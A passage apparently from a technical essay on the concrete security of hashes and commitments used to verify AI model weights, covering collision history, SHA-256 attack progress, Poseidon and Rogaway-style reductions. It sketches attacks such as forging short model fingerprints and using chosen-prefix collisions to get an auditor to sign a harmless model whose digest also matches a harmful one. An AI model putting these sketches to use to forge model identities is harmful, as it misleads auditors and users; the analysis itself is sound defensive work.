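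The second term also covers all the openings together. NanoZK allows an error of 2^-128 for each layer, whereas zkLLMPoT allows 2^-128 for the whole set. If there were as many openings as arguments, and each had an error of 2^-128, the total would be about 2^-117. Neither paper calculates the security loss in the reduction from the inner-product argument to discrete logarithms.

The choice of curve also affects security. zkLLMPoT uses BLS12-381, whose group has about 2^255 elements, so the general attack takes roughly 2^127 steps. But this curve is designed to support a pairing, a function that takes two points on the curve to an element of a much larger field. An attacker can use the pairing to move the problem into that 4,572-bit field (12 × 381), where some methods are faster than the general attack. Published estimates of their cost run from about 2^117 to about 2^126 steps. Converting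 the lowest estimate into a probability as the paper does gives a total of about 117 bits rather than 127.

This attack is not a practical danger, since nobody can carry out 2^117 steps. zkLLMPoT uses a curve with an efficient pairing, even though its commitments don't need one, because Liang and colleagues reused the graphics-processor code of an earlier system, zkLLM. Pallas, the curve in NanoZK, has no efficient pairing and so avoids this attack.

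### Shortened fingerprints of image models

People who share image-generating models often identify a file by a much shorter string. The Stable Diffusion web interface, a popular program for running such models at home, originally used a 32-bit string. According to its source file *sd models*, the program reads 64 kilobytes of the model, starting one megabyte into the file, hashes them with SHA-256 and keeps the first eight hexadecimal digits. A comment in the code calls this "prone to collisions".

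If the fingerprints were random, the birthday estimate would give an even chance of an accidental match among about 77,000 (1.18 × 2^16) files. Accidental matches are more likely among real files, because two models that differ only outside those 64 kilobytes always match. An attacker can produce a match without any search by copying the 64 kilobytes and changing anything in the rest of the file.

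In *change hash to sha256*, the developer AUTOMATIC switched the program to the SHA-256 digest of the whole file. The program displays the first ten digits. The change confused some users. In *My model hash is different from others with the identical model*, the Hugging Face user tintinbananas asked why a downloaded file showed 0873291ac5 when other people's posts gave a87fd7da. The user learned that these were the new and old fingerprints of the same file.

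Ten hex digits are 40 bits, so it takes about 2^20 (a million) trials to make two files with the same fingerprint. The attacker can avoid hashing several gigabytes on each trial by varying bits near the end of the file, saving SHA-256's running state from just before that point, and recomputing only the last block or two. A laptop can do a million of these trials in about a second. Matching the fingerprint of a model that someone else has published takes about 2^40 (1.1 trillion) trials, or 18 minutes at a billion trials per second.

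Short fingerprints remain in use. Civitai's *model versions*, a documentation page from a large site for sharing image models, lists six kinds of hash that anyone can use to look up a file. They include full SHA-256 and BLAKE3 digests, the shortened AutoV1 and AutoV2, and CRC32, a 32-bit checksum designed to catch transmission errors. In Civitai's example, the AutoV2 value of a 6.8-gigabyte model is the first ten digits of its SHA-256 digest. A value this short works well for finding out which model a file is supposed to be, but it gives no assurance that the file is that model if somebody had a reason to fake it.

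The web interface still accepts the old eight-digit fingerprints. When it registers a model, it adds the file to a lookup table under its old fingerprint, new fingerprint and full digest. If two files share an old fingerprint, the one registered later replaces the earlier one under that entry, so a request for the earlier model by its old fingerprint loads the later one.

A digest also protects only the data that went into it. DiffSynth-Studio's *diffsynth.core.loader*, the documentation of another image-generation toolkit, describes a "model hash" that depends on the names and shapes of the weight arrays but not on their values. This is suitable for recognising a model's type, which is what the toolkit uses it for. But every retrained copy with the same layout has the same hash, however long the digest is.

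### What the number is good for, and what it inherits

The best argument for concrete security is that people can use it to make decisions. It applies to SHA-256, AES and particular elliptic curves as they are, so nobody has to imagine larger versions of them. A user of CBC-MAC can work out from the bounds when to change keys. The bounds also show that 40 bits are enough to label a model among people who trust each other, but not to stop a forger.

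A concrete bound also shows designers which changes would improve security. In zkLLMPoT, the statistical error is already 2^-209, so more rounds of checking would add nothing, while a different curve might add several bits. In NanoZK, going from 12 blocks to 32 reduces security by only 1.3 bits. An asymptotic theorem would show only that both systems have negligible error.

But a concrete bound for a scheme still depends on how secure the scheme's components are. Rogaway's 2^-55 is added to the insecurity of AES, which no theorem bounds. Bellare finds the term "provable security" somewhat misleading, because the proof shows only that breaking the scheme means breaking the underlying component, and he sometimes says "reductionist security" instead.

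Other assumptions do not appear in the formula. When AUTOMATIC introduced the full SHA-256 digest, the program also began to store each digest and reuse it unless the file's modification date was newer than the stored date. Someone who can replace the model file can also set its date back, and the program will keep showing the old digest. This attack does not require a collision, so the 128-bit strength of SHA-256 does not prevent it.

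For NanoZK, the corresponding risk is a mistake in the circuits. Suppose we think there is a one-in-a-million chance that they contain an error a provider could exploit. The chance of accepting a false output could then be about as high, and the cryptographic bound of 3 × 10^-37 would change it only in the 37th decimal place.

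## Security as a history of failed attacks: the engineer's standard

People trust the 128-bit collision strength of SHA-256 because cryptanalysts have tried to beat a birthday search since NIST standardised the function in 2002, and none has succeeded. Many engineers treat such a record as the main evidence that a function is secure, with proofs as a supplement. The Financial Cryptography blog post *Hubristic Cryptography* (2004) quotes a textbook that calls this view the "Fundamental Tenet of Cryptography": if many smart people have failed to solve a problem, probably nobody will solve it soon.

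### How failed attacks become evidence

A function that nobody has tried to break also has a clean record, so a clean record is evidence of security only if capable people had the full design, enough time and a reason to attack it. NIST created these conditions for SHA-3, a later standard than SHA-256, by holding an open competition from 2007 to 2012. Designers submitted 64 functions. NIST admitted 51 to the first round, 14 to the second and 5 to the final, which Keccak won. Published attacks eliminated dozens of the others, often within months.

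Cryptanalysts usually begin by attacking a weakened version of a hash function. SHA-256 mixes each 512-bit block into its running state in 64 steps, and attacking 20 steps is much easier than attacking all 64. Researchers publish attacks on more and more steps, and engineers treat the steps not yet attacked as a safety margin. If progress is gradual, users have time to switch to another function before anybody can attack the full version.

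Failed attacks are evidence about the exact function people use. Unlike a security proof, this evidence doesn't depend on a definition of what an attacker may do. That dependence is one reason some cryptographers distrust proofs.

### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, review fifteen years of their own criticism of security proofs. They say proofs make designers more precise and rule out some kinds of attack. But they prefer the word "argument", because they think "proof" suggests a certainty that no real system has. A proof may describe a slightly different system from the real one, leave out something an attacker can do, rest on a false assumption, or contain a mistake.

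Their clearest example is Bluetooth. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point on an elliptic curve, and they use the points to agree on a secret key. Each device then hashes the exchanged values and displays six digits for the owner to compare. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this is secure. Nine years later Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. The devices hash only the x-coordinate of each point, so an attacker between them can set the y-coordinates to zero without changing the six digits. A quarter of the time, both devices then arrive at a key that the attacker knows. Lindell's proof assumed that the devices hash the whole point. The hash function itself worked, but its input left out data that mattered. A compute record could have the same fault if its digest omitted a field.

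Koblitz and Menezes also list assumptions that failed. The designers of one encryption scheme claimed at least 80 bits of security for two sets of parameters, and attackers recovered the private keys in 5 and 30 minutes. The security proof for XMSS-T, a hash-based signature scheme, depended on the assumption that no output of a certain function has exactly one preimage. For a random function, about 37 percent of outputs do. Chris Peikert pointed out the error and a repair, but the repair could weaken the bound by a factor of about 2^60. By then the designers of SPHINCS+, a candidate for a NIST standard, had used the faulty result in their own proof, which they later corrected. Nobody had broken XMSS-T or SPHINCS+, but the original proofs did not establish the stated level of security.

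For these reasons Koblitz and Menezes put more weight on "old-fashioned cryptanalysis" and on sound engineering, including precautions that no proof requires. For example, a signature scheme can meet the standard definition of security even if an attacker can make a new key pair under which somebody else's signature is also valid. In 2015 a researcher found that this would have let an attacker obtain a certificate for any website under a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority. Signers can prevent the standard form of this attack by including their public key in the message they sign.

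In 2006, Goldreich had replied to an earlier article by the two. Because attackers look for what a designer did not expect, he trusts the designer's intuition only about simple things. He thinks we can form a reasonable opinion on whether a function is hard to invert, but can rarely do so on whether a complicated protocol meets a complicated definition, so we should assume the simple claim and prove the complicated one from it. He also objects to arguing that a scheme must be secure because it closely resembles one with a proof, since the proof may depend on the detail that changed.

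When a scheme with a proof fails, Goldreich usually blames the definition. For example, some texts called encryption secure if an attacker could not recover the key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition. He concludes that designers need better definitions and more careful proofs. He also says that schemes based on intuition have failed "way more often" than schemes with clear definitions and rigorous analysis.

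Neither side measures how often proofs fail. Goldreich gives no figures for his comparison, and Koblitz and Menezes collected failures, so their list does not show what share of proofs go wrong. The dispute matters less for SHA-256 than for the systems that use it, because Goldreich also starts from assumptions that nobody has proved and only cryptanalysis can test. His approach has a clear advantage for a Merkle tree because the proof is a few lines long and lets cryptanalysts concentrate on SHA-256 instead of examining every system that contains a tree.

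### MD5, and why a chosen prefix matters

Some hash functions have failed. Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992. Its digest is 128 bits long, so a birthday search for a collision would need about 2^64 trials. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its inner component for a non-standard starting state, and advised against using MD5 where collisions matter. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented collisions for the full function, which they could produce in about an hour on a large computer. Two years later a laptop could find one in about a minute.

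These were identical-prefix collisions. The two files begin with the same data, differ in a short stretch that the attack fills with random-looking bits, and then continue with the same data. If a developer made two model files this way, the files would differ in 128 bytes, or 64 two-byte weights, and would behave almost identically. The attack achieves little if the files hold only numbers, but it becomes dangerous if they contain a program that checks those bytes and acts on the result, which some older model formats allow. Leurent and Peyrin (2019), in *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions*, note more generally that identical-prefix collisions rarely break real protocols because the attacker has limited control over the colliding messages.

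A chosen-prefix collision removes this limit because the attacker can start with any two files. Suppose a developer wants to get an auditor's approval for a harmless model and then distribute a harmful one.

1. The developer trains both models with the same architecture, so that their files have the same length.
2. It adds a small array of numbers to the end of each file. Neither model uses this array.
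3. It runs the attack, which finds one filling for the harmless file's array and another for the harmful file's, such that the hash function is in the same internal state at the end of both files.
4. The two files now have the same digest. The auditor tests the harmless one and signs its digest, and the signature is also valid for the harmful one.

The developer can choose both models freely, and about a kilobyte of added data is enough. A birthday search can achieve the same result by varying unimportant bits, so the distinction matters only for attacks faster than a birthday search.

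Researchers produced the first chosen-prefix collision for MD5 in 2006. In December 2008 a team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to prepare two certificates with the same MD5 digest. A commercial certificate authority signed the harmless one. The signature was also valid for the other, which the team could have used to issue certificates for any website. In 2012, eight years after Wang's announcement, investigators found that Flame, a program that spied on computers in the Middle East, carried a forged Microsoft code-signing certificate made with an MD5 collision. The certificate made Flame look like a genuine Windows update.

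### SHA-1, and how a standard retires

SHA-1 has a 160-bit digest, so finding a collision by birthday search takes about 2^80 trials. In January 2005, the best published collision attack covered 53 of its 80 steps. The next month, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack on all 80 steps, estimated to take about 2^69 hash operations.

Nobody carried out such an attack until 2017, when a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. ComplexDiscovery's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger* puts the cost at $110,000 in rented computing and says the collision came three years earlier than cryptographers expected.

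The first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 followed in Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, published in January 2020. They had reduced the work needed for an ordinary collision to about 2^61.2 operations and for a chosen-prefix collision to 2^63.4, less than five times as many. The computation ran for two months on 900 gaming graphics cards, and the security company Cryptomathic reports that it cost $75,000. Leurent and Peyrin (2020) used it to make two keys for PGP, an email encryption system, with different identities but colliding certificates. A SHA-1 signature vouching for the first key was therefore also valid for the second. The older branch of GnuPG, a widely used PGP program, still used SHA-1 for such signatures by default.

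A standards body usually retires a function in stages. It discourages new uses, then forbids them while still allowing people to check old signatures, and finally withdraws the function.

| Date | Attacks on SHA-1 | NIST's response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Attack on all 80 steps, in theory | |
| March 2006 | | Tells federal agencies to stop using it for signatures by the end of 2010 |
| End of 2013 | | Disallows it for new signatures |
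| February 2017 | First actual collision | |
| January 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision | |
| December 2022 | | Announces complete withdrawal |
| 31 December 2030 | | Deadline for withdrawal |

NIST's ban on new signatures came almost nine years after the theoretical attack but three years before anyone demonstrated a collision. The complete withdrawal will come almost 26 years after that attack. Part of the delay is technical, because a signer cannot change functions until everyone who checks the signatures supports the new one, and archives still have to check old signatures. Another reason, according to Stevens in *First Collision for Full SHA 1*, is that many companies kept SHA-1 because an actual collision had seemed impractical for eleven years. They were still using it for documents and website certificates in 2017.

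### The SHA-1 that remains in model repositories

Git, the program that most developers use to track versions of their files, still depends on SHA-1. This affects AI models because every model on Hugging Face is a Git repository. Users pin an exact version of a model by giving its commit identifier, a SHA-1 digest of 40 hexadecimal digits.

The commit identifier is the digest of a short record that contains the digest of a directory listing, and the listing contains a SHA-1 digest of each file. Git does not handle large files well, so the repository usually stores the weights separately and keeps a small pointer file that contains their SHA-256 digest. An attacker has to break SHA-256 to replace the weights without changing the pointer file. But SHA-1 alone protects the pointer file, the configuration and any program code in the repository.

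An outsider would need a second preimage to change a pinned version, and nobody can find one for SHA-1, or even for MD5. But the repository's author or a contributor could prepare two versions of a small file with the same SHA-1 hash, if the file tolerates some meaningless bytes. A signature in the OpenSSF format avoids this problem because it does not rely on SHA-1.

Since 2017 Git has used a version of SHA-1 that inspects each block for the patterns that known collision attacks leave behind, and rejects files that contain them. Reis (2026), in *Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection*, measured how much this check slows a Git server program. On an Apple M4 chip, a common library with the check hashed 856 mebibytes per second, against 2,979 for plain SHA-1. The program took 12.5 seconds to verify the 421,292 objects of Git's own repository, and SHA-1 took up 84 percent of that time.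 Reis wrote a replacement that reaches 68 to 81 percent of the speed of plain SHA-1. The check works against the published attacks, but a new kind of attack might leave different patterns. Git has supported SHA-256 since 2020, and Reis thinks everyone should ideally use it, but existing repositories would have to migrate.

### SHA-256 in 2026

The best collision attack on SHA-256 covers 38 of its 64 steps. By 2013 cryptanalysts had reached 31 steps in theory and 28 in practice, and nobody got past 31 for more than a decade. A 2024 version of the 31-step attack took 2^49.8 operations but needed an impractical 2^48 units of memory. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256*, nearly eliminated the memory requirement and found a collision in 1.2 hours with 64 processor threads.

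Progress was much faster in 2026. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added six steps at once. In this type of attack, the attacker tracks a small difference between two inputs through the steps and makes it cancel out. Researchers had designed the central part of these difference patterns by hand, and Zhang and colleagues wrote software to search for it. In May, *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised the practical record from 31 steps to 35. In June, many of the same researchers reached 38 steps in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

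| Steps of SHA-256 | Cost of the best collision attack | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | | practical |
| 36 | 2^58.1 | within reach |
| 38 | 2^104.3 | theoretical |
| 39 | no known gain over 2^128 | |
| 64 (full) | no known gain over 2^128 | |

The attack on 36 steps would take fewer operations than the SHA-1 collisions that researchers have already computed. The attack on 38 steps is about 13 million times faster than a birthday search, but still far beyond any computer. The number of operations rises by a factor of 2^46 from 36 to 38 steps, or 2^23 per step on average. Another factor of 2^23 would bring it to about 2^127, which fits with the finding that the method gives no useful attack on 39 steps.

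How much protection the remaining 26 steps provide is uncertain. Attacks on SHA-256 have reached 59 percent of its steps. Attacks on SHA-1 had reached 66 percent in January 2005, and a month later they covered the whole function. SHA-256 has a more complicated step function, and the 2026 results extend known techniques with better searches, so a similar collapse is not the default expectation. But nobody gained a step for twelve years, and then two teams gained seven in a few months, so the number of steps left is a poor guide to how soon an attack will cover them all.

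The record is better for users who need only second-preimage resistance. Preimage attacks on SHA-256 reach 45 steps, more than collision attacks do, but the original 45-step attack, from 2012, was less than twice as fast as brute-force search. No one has found a practical preimage attack on MD5 in more than thirty years, though anyone can now make MD5 collisions on a laptop.

The record of failed attacks also covers only the attackers who have tried so far. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two attacks that its researchers found with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that had reached the third round of a NIST selection process. The other targets a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds. According to Anthropic, neither affects any system in use.

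ETH Zurich, three other universities and Anthropic released a benchmark called CryptanalysisBench the same month. Five AI models broke 65 to 86 percent of the schemes in its easier tier and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in its harder tier (The Hacker News, 2026). These results do not concern SHA-256. But if AI systems can do in weeks what used to take specialists years, functions that few specialists have studied are likely to fail first, because more of their weaknesses remain undiscovered.

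### Hash functions for succinct proofs

Some of the least-studied hash functions are the ones best suited to succinct proofs. If a developer wants to prove a fact about a model and show that its weights match a published digest, the proof must also show that the hash was computed correctly. Many proof systems work with numbers in a large finite field, where the work of proving depends mainly on the number of multiplications. SHA-256 shifts and combines individual bits. Processors do this quickly, but expressing it in such a field takes roughly 25,000 to 30,000 multiplications for each 512-bit block.

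Poseidon, published in 2019, works with field elements directly. A common version holds three elements of about 255 bits each and processes two elements of input at a time. Its main operation raises an element to the fifth power, which takes three multiplications. It does this to all three elements in 8 rounds and to one element in 57 more, so it performs the operation 81 times and uses 243 multiplications. SHA-256 needs about a hundred times as many for almost the same amount of data. For the two-terabyte checkpoint, Poseidon needs about 8 × 10^12 multiplications and SHA-256 about 8 × 10^14.

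Poseidon's simple algebra also lets an attacker write the function as a short list of equations and try to solve them. Cryptanalysts mostly attack Poseidon this way. The years of failed attacks on SHA-256 are little evidence that Poseidon is secure, because those attacks tracked differences between bits.

Cryptanalysts have studied Poseidon and its relatives for less than ten years. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has paid people to attack weakened versions of these functions. It offered between $4,000 and $26,000 for breaking versions of one of them, Feistel-MiMC, and replaced the first set of parameters after somebody broke it, according to its *ZK Hash Function Cryptanalysis Bounties* page. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, calls Poseidon's security "currently unclear" in *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm "Poseidon"*, an account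 of a study of the function.

On 13 August 2026 Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, announced that the Foundation would abandon Poseidon for Ethereum's base layer and use SHA or BLAKE instead. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (2026) reports that twelve days earlier the Foundation had paused a collision prize, which had a budget of $992,000 and was due to run until January 2029. Researchers have claimed partial collisions and have found preimages for versions with fewer rounds, but nobody has published a practical break of a recommended version with all its rounds. Like Poseidon, SHA-256 is unbroken, but Poseidon has a much shorter record of withstanding attacks, and its largest sponsor has stopped paying for part of the research that would extend that record.

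A developer can limit its dependence on Poseidon by publishing two Merkle roots for the same weights, one made with SHA-256 and one with Poseidon. Proofs use the Poseidon root, and an inspector with access to the weights computes both roots once to confirm that they come from the same weights. If somebody later breaks Poseidon, the SHA-256 root still identifies the weights, but the developer would have to replace the proofs.

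## Does it matter that collisions exist for every fixed hash function?

Nobody has published a collision for SHA-256, but counting proves that collisions exist. There are 2^257 strings of 257 bits and only 2^256 digests, so some of the strings must share a digest. At that length alone there are at least 2^256 colliding pairs. For one-megabyte pieces of a checkpoint, each digest is shared by an average of 2^7,999,744 possible pieces. The same argument works for any function that has more inputs than digests, however well designed, but it doesn't show how to find a collision.

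### A program that exists but that nobody knows

Some of these collisions are short. There are 2^257 − 1 strings of 256 bits or fewer, which is still more than the number of digests, so two strings of at most 32 bytes each must collide. Call them X and X′, and consider a program with two lines:

1. Print X.
2. Print X′.

The program is about a hundred bytes long, runs almost instantly and outputs a SHA-256 collision every time. *A footnote on collision-resistance*, a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, shows such a program for SHA-512, with most of the two colliding strings left blank because nobody knows them.

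The statement "no efficient attacker exists" is therefore false for SHA-256 and for every other fixed hash function. The concrete definition measures an attacker's advantage against its running time, and this program has an advantage of 1 after fewer than a thousand steps. Taken literally, this definition gives SHA-256 about 10 bits of collision strength instead of 128. Users are protected only because no one knows X and X′.

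Ciphers and signatures avoid this problem because each user draws a secret key at random. A program with one 128-bit key written into it would work against one user in 2^128. SHA-256 has no key, so a program with a single collision written into it works against every user.

### Drawing the function at random

The traditional solution defines collision resistance only for a keyed family of hash functions, where the challenger draws the key after the attacker's program is fixed. The program then needs a stored collision for every key that might be drawn. At 64 bytes per collision, a petabyte holds about 16 trillion collisions, enough for about 2^-84 of all 128-bit keys. It is therefore possible that no efficient attacker exists for a keyed family.

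The keyed definition is hard to apply to SHA-256 because nobody drew that function from a family. In a textbook chapter, Bellare and Rogaway treat the older SHA-1 as one member of a family whose key is the four constants used in its steps. In *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, Rogaway (2007) considers using SHA-1's starting value as the key instead. He finds this unconvincing because NIST never said that it drew the value at random, and an attack that worked for this value would probably work for others too. He also thinks that the keyed definition does not capture cryptanalysts' goal of publishing a collision for the one function that NIST specified.

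Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, add that cryptanalysts have little reason to study a family of variants that nobody uses. They make this point about AES, but it applies equally to SHA-256, because the long record of failed attacks on it concerns only that one function. A theorem about a randomly chosen member of a family also guarantees nothing about a particular member, so it helps a regulator only if someone actually picks the function by drawing a random key.

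### Rogaway's explicit reductions

Rogaway keeps the hash function fixed and rewords the theorems. The usual theorem about a protocol that uses a hash function is that if an efficient attack on the protocol exists, then an efficient program that finds collisions exists. With SHA-256, such a program exists anyway, namely the two-line program that prints a collision. The theorem would therefore hold even for a protocol that anyone could break.

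His version instead gives a procedure that turns an attack on the protocol into a collision. In its stronger form, the procedure only has to run the attack and needs no information about how the attack works. A regulator needs this stronger form because a developer that cheats is unlikely to explain its method.

Rogaway calls this the human-ignorance approach. Anyone who can break the protocol can use the procedure to produce a collision, so nobody can break the protocol until someone can produce a collision. He makes the same point about signature schemes based on factoring. If nobody can factor huge numbers for another hundred years, schemes with an explicit reduction will resist forgery for that long, even if a fast factoring program exists that nobody has found.

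One of his examples is the standard practice of hashing a message and signing the digest, which model-signing tools also follow. Suppose a program can forge such signatures. The procedure generates a signing key, runs the forger, signs every message the forger submits, and keeps a list of the digests. If the forger then outputs a valid signature on a new message whose digest is on the list, the procedure has found a collision. If the digest is not on the list, the forger has signed a digest that the procedure never signed, which breaks the signature algorithm itself. The forger's chance of success is therefore at most the chance of finding a collision plus the chance of breaking the signature algorithm, for attackers that run for about as long as the forger.

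### A Merkle tree over training checkpoints

The same approach works for a Merkle tree. Suppose a developer saves 1,024 checkpoints of two terabytes each during a training run and commits to all of them with one root. If the developer pads each checkpoint to 2^21 one-megabyte pieces, the tree has 2^31 leaves and a depth of 31.

An opening consists of a piece and 31 neighbouring digests. The binary digits of the position number determine whether each neighbour goes on the left or the right. Before hashing, the verifier puts a 0 byte in front of a piece and a 1 byte in front of a pair of digests. It rejects any opening without exactly 31 neighbours.

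Now suppose the developer shows an auditor the piece m at some position, and later shows a regulator a different piece m′ at the same position, and both openings match the root. Anyone who has the two openings can find a collision as follows:

1. Hash m, with its leading byte, to get v0. Hash m′ in the same way to get w0.
2. At each level j from 1 to 31, join the previous value to its neighbour from the opening and hash the result. This gives v1 to v31 for the first opening and w1 to w31 for the second.
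3. Find the lowest level j at which vj equals wj.
4. Print the two inputs that produced vj and wj.

Step 3 always succeeds, because v31 and w31 both equal the root. If the lowest level where the values match is 0, the two inputs are m and m′ with their leading bytes, and these differ. At any higher level, the values from the level below differ and occupy the same half of each input, so the inputs differ too. In both cases the procedure prints two different inputs with the same digest.

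The procedure computes 64 hashes, which takes a few milliseconds, and never fails. A developer who can open a position in two ways with probability p can therefore find a SHA-256 collision with probability p in almost the same time. The procedure has no hard-coded collision and would work just as well with another hash function.

Rogaway gives a similar procedure for functions like SHA-256, which process a long input block by block. If the collision is between two one-megabyte pieces, the auditor can work back from the last block to the point where the two computations merge. That yields two different 96-byte inputs that give the same output from SHA-256's block function, so the evidence fits in 192 bytes.

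Anyone can check this evidence by recomputing two hashes, without trusting the auditor or the regulator. Producing the evidence requires both openings, so auditors should keep the openings they receive. An auditor who deletes an opening after checking it cannot later prove that the developer showed somebody else a different piece.

### What counts as explicit

Rogaway's theorems require that the procedure be "explicitly given", but he does not define this phrase, and Bernstein and Lange show that it is surprisingly hard to define. If it means that the procedure appears somewhere in the proof, then someone could write a proof that goes through every pair among 2^256 + 1 different inputs. For each pair, the proof would say that if SHA-256 collides on that pair, the procedure is the program that prints it. At least one pair must collide, because SHA-256 has only 2^256 possible outputs. The proof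 is therefore valid, and it would "prove" the security of a worthless protocol.

Limiting the length of proofs does not solve the problem, because the one case that holds makes a short proof by itself. That proof exists even though nobody knows which case it is, just as the two-line program exists.

Bernstein and Lange find one wording that works: write the whole procedure into the theorem statement, so that anyone who has the theorem also has the procedure. They consider this too cumbersome for cryptography in general. In some proofs, the number of procedures depends on the attack, and anyone who combined several theorems would have to include all their procedures in the result. These are serious drawbacks for a complicated protocol, but the Merkle tree procedure has only four steps, so it is easy to write out.

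### Counting only attackers that somebody could find

Bernstein and Lange prefer to keep a definition of security, but one that excludes attacks nobody could find. In their definition, a program B prints an attack A that tries to break the system. They limit the size of B, the resources used to run B and the resources used to run A. The system's insecurity is the highest success probability of any A within these limits.

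A machine that searches for AES keys counts as a real attack under this definition, because its design is repetitive enough for a small program to print. An attack that depends on an enormous table does not count if filling the table takes too much computation. For hash functions, the hope is that B will be too small to contain a collision.

Unfortunately, SHA-256 collisions are so short that any B large enough to print an interesting attack could also contain a collision. Bernstein and Lange think their definition is meaningful for digests of about a megabyte, but they leave SHA-512 as an open problem, and SHA-256 digests are half as long as those of SHA-512. A megabyte digest would be as long as the pieces in the Merkle tree, so hashing them would save nothing.

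Bernstein and Lange also consider a hash function with a planted collision. A manufacturer could take a good function and two random strings of a gigabyte each, and change the function so that both strings have the same digest. The manufacturer would know a collision, but no small program could print it, so the function would still meet the definition of collision resistance. Bernstein and Lange reply that no small program could compute this function either, and they suggest restricting the definition to functions that a small program can compute, such as SHA-256. A designer might still plant a short collision by choosing the constants carefully, but SHA-256's constants come from the roots of small primes, which leaves a designer little freedom to do this.

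### Attacks that take longer to find than to run

Bernstein and Lange mainly argue that the problem extends beyond hash functions. Their clearest example is P-256, a widely used elliptic curve on which the usual attack takes about 2^128 steps to compute a discrete logarithm.

In this attack, each point on the curve determines the next point in a walk, so two walks that meet stay together. An attacker can prepare about 2^86 long walks from known starting points and store their endpoints. To recover a user's secret key, the attacker starts a new walk from the user's public key. Within about 2^87 steps, this walk has a good chance of joining one of the prepared walks, which reveals the key. Ignoring small factors, this search takes about 2^86 steps, but preparing the table takes about 2^170.

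The usual concrete definition counts only the 2^86, because the finished attack program exists whether or not anyone could write it. In practice, an attacker would also have to do the precomputation, which makes this attack far slower than the ordinary one. Even if the attacker used the table against 2^40 different keys, preparing it would take 2^130 steps per key, compared with 2^128 for attacking each key directly.

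This affects the numbers reported for zkLLMPoT, whose security bound includes an attacker's best chance of solving a discrete logarithm in t steps. For t = 2^64, the usual estimate is t²/2^255, or 2^-127. If the attacker can use a precomputed table and the steps to build it aren't counted, the estimate becomes t³/2^255, or 2^-63. The second number is correct if "the best attacker" is read literally, but the first describes real attackers better, because building the table would take about 2^128 steps, as many as solving a discrete logarithm without one.

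Bernstein and Lange argue that relying on the lower security estimate, which ignores the work of precomputation, can leave users less secure, because users have limited computing resources and choose between systems. They describe a user of DSA, an older signature algorithm, whose resources just allow a 3,072-bit modulus and a 256-bit subgroup. The lower estimate would lead this user to enlarge the subgroup to about 330 bits and, to stay within the same limits, shrink the modulus to about 2,705 bits. That change loses several bits of security against real attackers.

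They also recommend measuring an attack by the area of the chip that runs it multiplied by the running time. By this measure, precomputation gives no advantage against P-256, because a chip big enough to hold a table of 2^86 entries could attack the curve just as fast without any precomputed data. Precomputation still helps against SHA-256, since a collision takes up only 64 bytes, so hash functions remain the hardest case.

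### A salt chosen by the verifier

A verifier can turn SHA-256 into a keyed family by sending the developer a random string, called a salt, which the developer must put at the start of every input. In an ordinary commitment, the developer chooses the random string, so it does not stop them from preparing a collision.

A verifier's salt makes stored collisions almost useless. A stored pair works only if both strings begin with the salt, which has a probability of 2^-256 per pair for a 256-bit salt. The same applies to a pair that a designer planted in the function. The salt cannot make collisions easier to find, because any collision between salted inputs is also an ordinary SHA-256 collision, so the Merkle tree procedure still applies.

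The salt also limits how long the developer has to search. Suppose an auditor sends the salt at six in the evening and requires the root by midnight. The developer has six hours to find a collision and build it into the tree. After midnight the root is fixed, and a developer who has not prepared a collision must find a new input that hashes to one of the roughly 2^32 digests already in the tree, which takes about 2^224 trials.

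A salt does little against fast attacks. A laptop can find an MD5 collision in about a minute, whatever the inputs begin with, so salting MD5 would delay the developer by only that minute. A salt also would not stop a designer who had built a general method for finding collisions into the hash function, rather than a single colliding pair. An ordinary birthday search on a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 trials with or without a salt.

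How much a salt helps against stored data also depends on where it enters the computation. In *Optimal Security for Keyed Hash Functions*, Freitag, Ghoshal and Komargodski treat the hash function as ideal and consider an attacker who has unlimited time to prepare S bits of data, then learns the key and can compute T more hashes. For an n-bit digest and a κ-bit key, the attacker can always succeed with probability about S/2^κ + T²/2^n, either by using a stored collision for that key or by finding one with a birthday search.

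If the key is used only with the first block, the second term grows to about ST²/2^n. The attacker can prepare collisions for many internal states and, after learning the key, look for blocks that lead to one of those states. Freitag and colleagues calculate the effect for an ideal function with SHA-1's 160-bit digest. An attacker who has about 1,000 terabytes of storage and computes three billion hashes per second over a long weekend would succeed with probability about 2^-7. If the key were used with every block, the probability would be about 2^-60.

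Those figures leave out the attacker's preparation, which would require finding and storing trillions of collisions at about 2^80 hashes each. For a 256-bit digest, the formula gives the same attacker a chance of only 2^-103, even if the key enters only with the first block. A salt at the start of each SHA-256 input is therefore enough to protect against any attacker of this size.

Freitag and colleagues put the key into every hash computation in a Merkle tree, from the leaves to the root. With SHA-256 this adds almost no computation, because two digests and a leading byte already fill more than one 64-byte block, and a 32-byte salt used as the key fits into the unused part of the second.

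The larger drawback is that each new salt gives a new root, so the developer has to hash everything again for each verifier. This takes about half an hour for a two-terabyte checkpoint at one gigabyte per second. A publisher cannot do this for every person who downloads a model. But those users mostly need protection from outsiders, who would have to find a second preimage, so they need a salt less.

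### The claim that remains, and who objects to it

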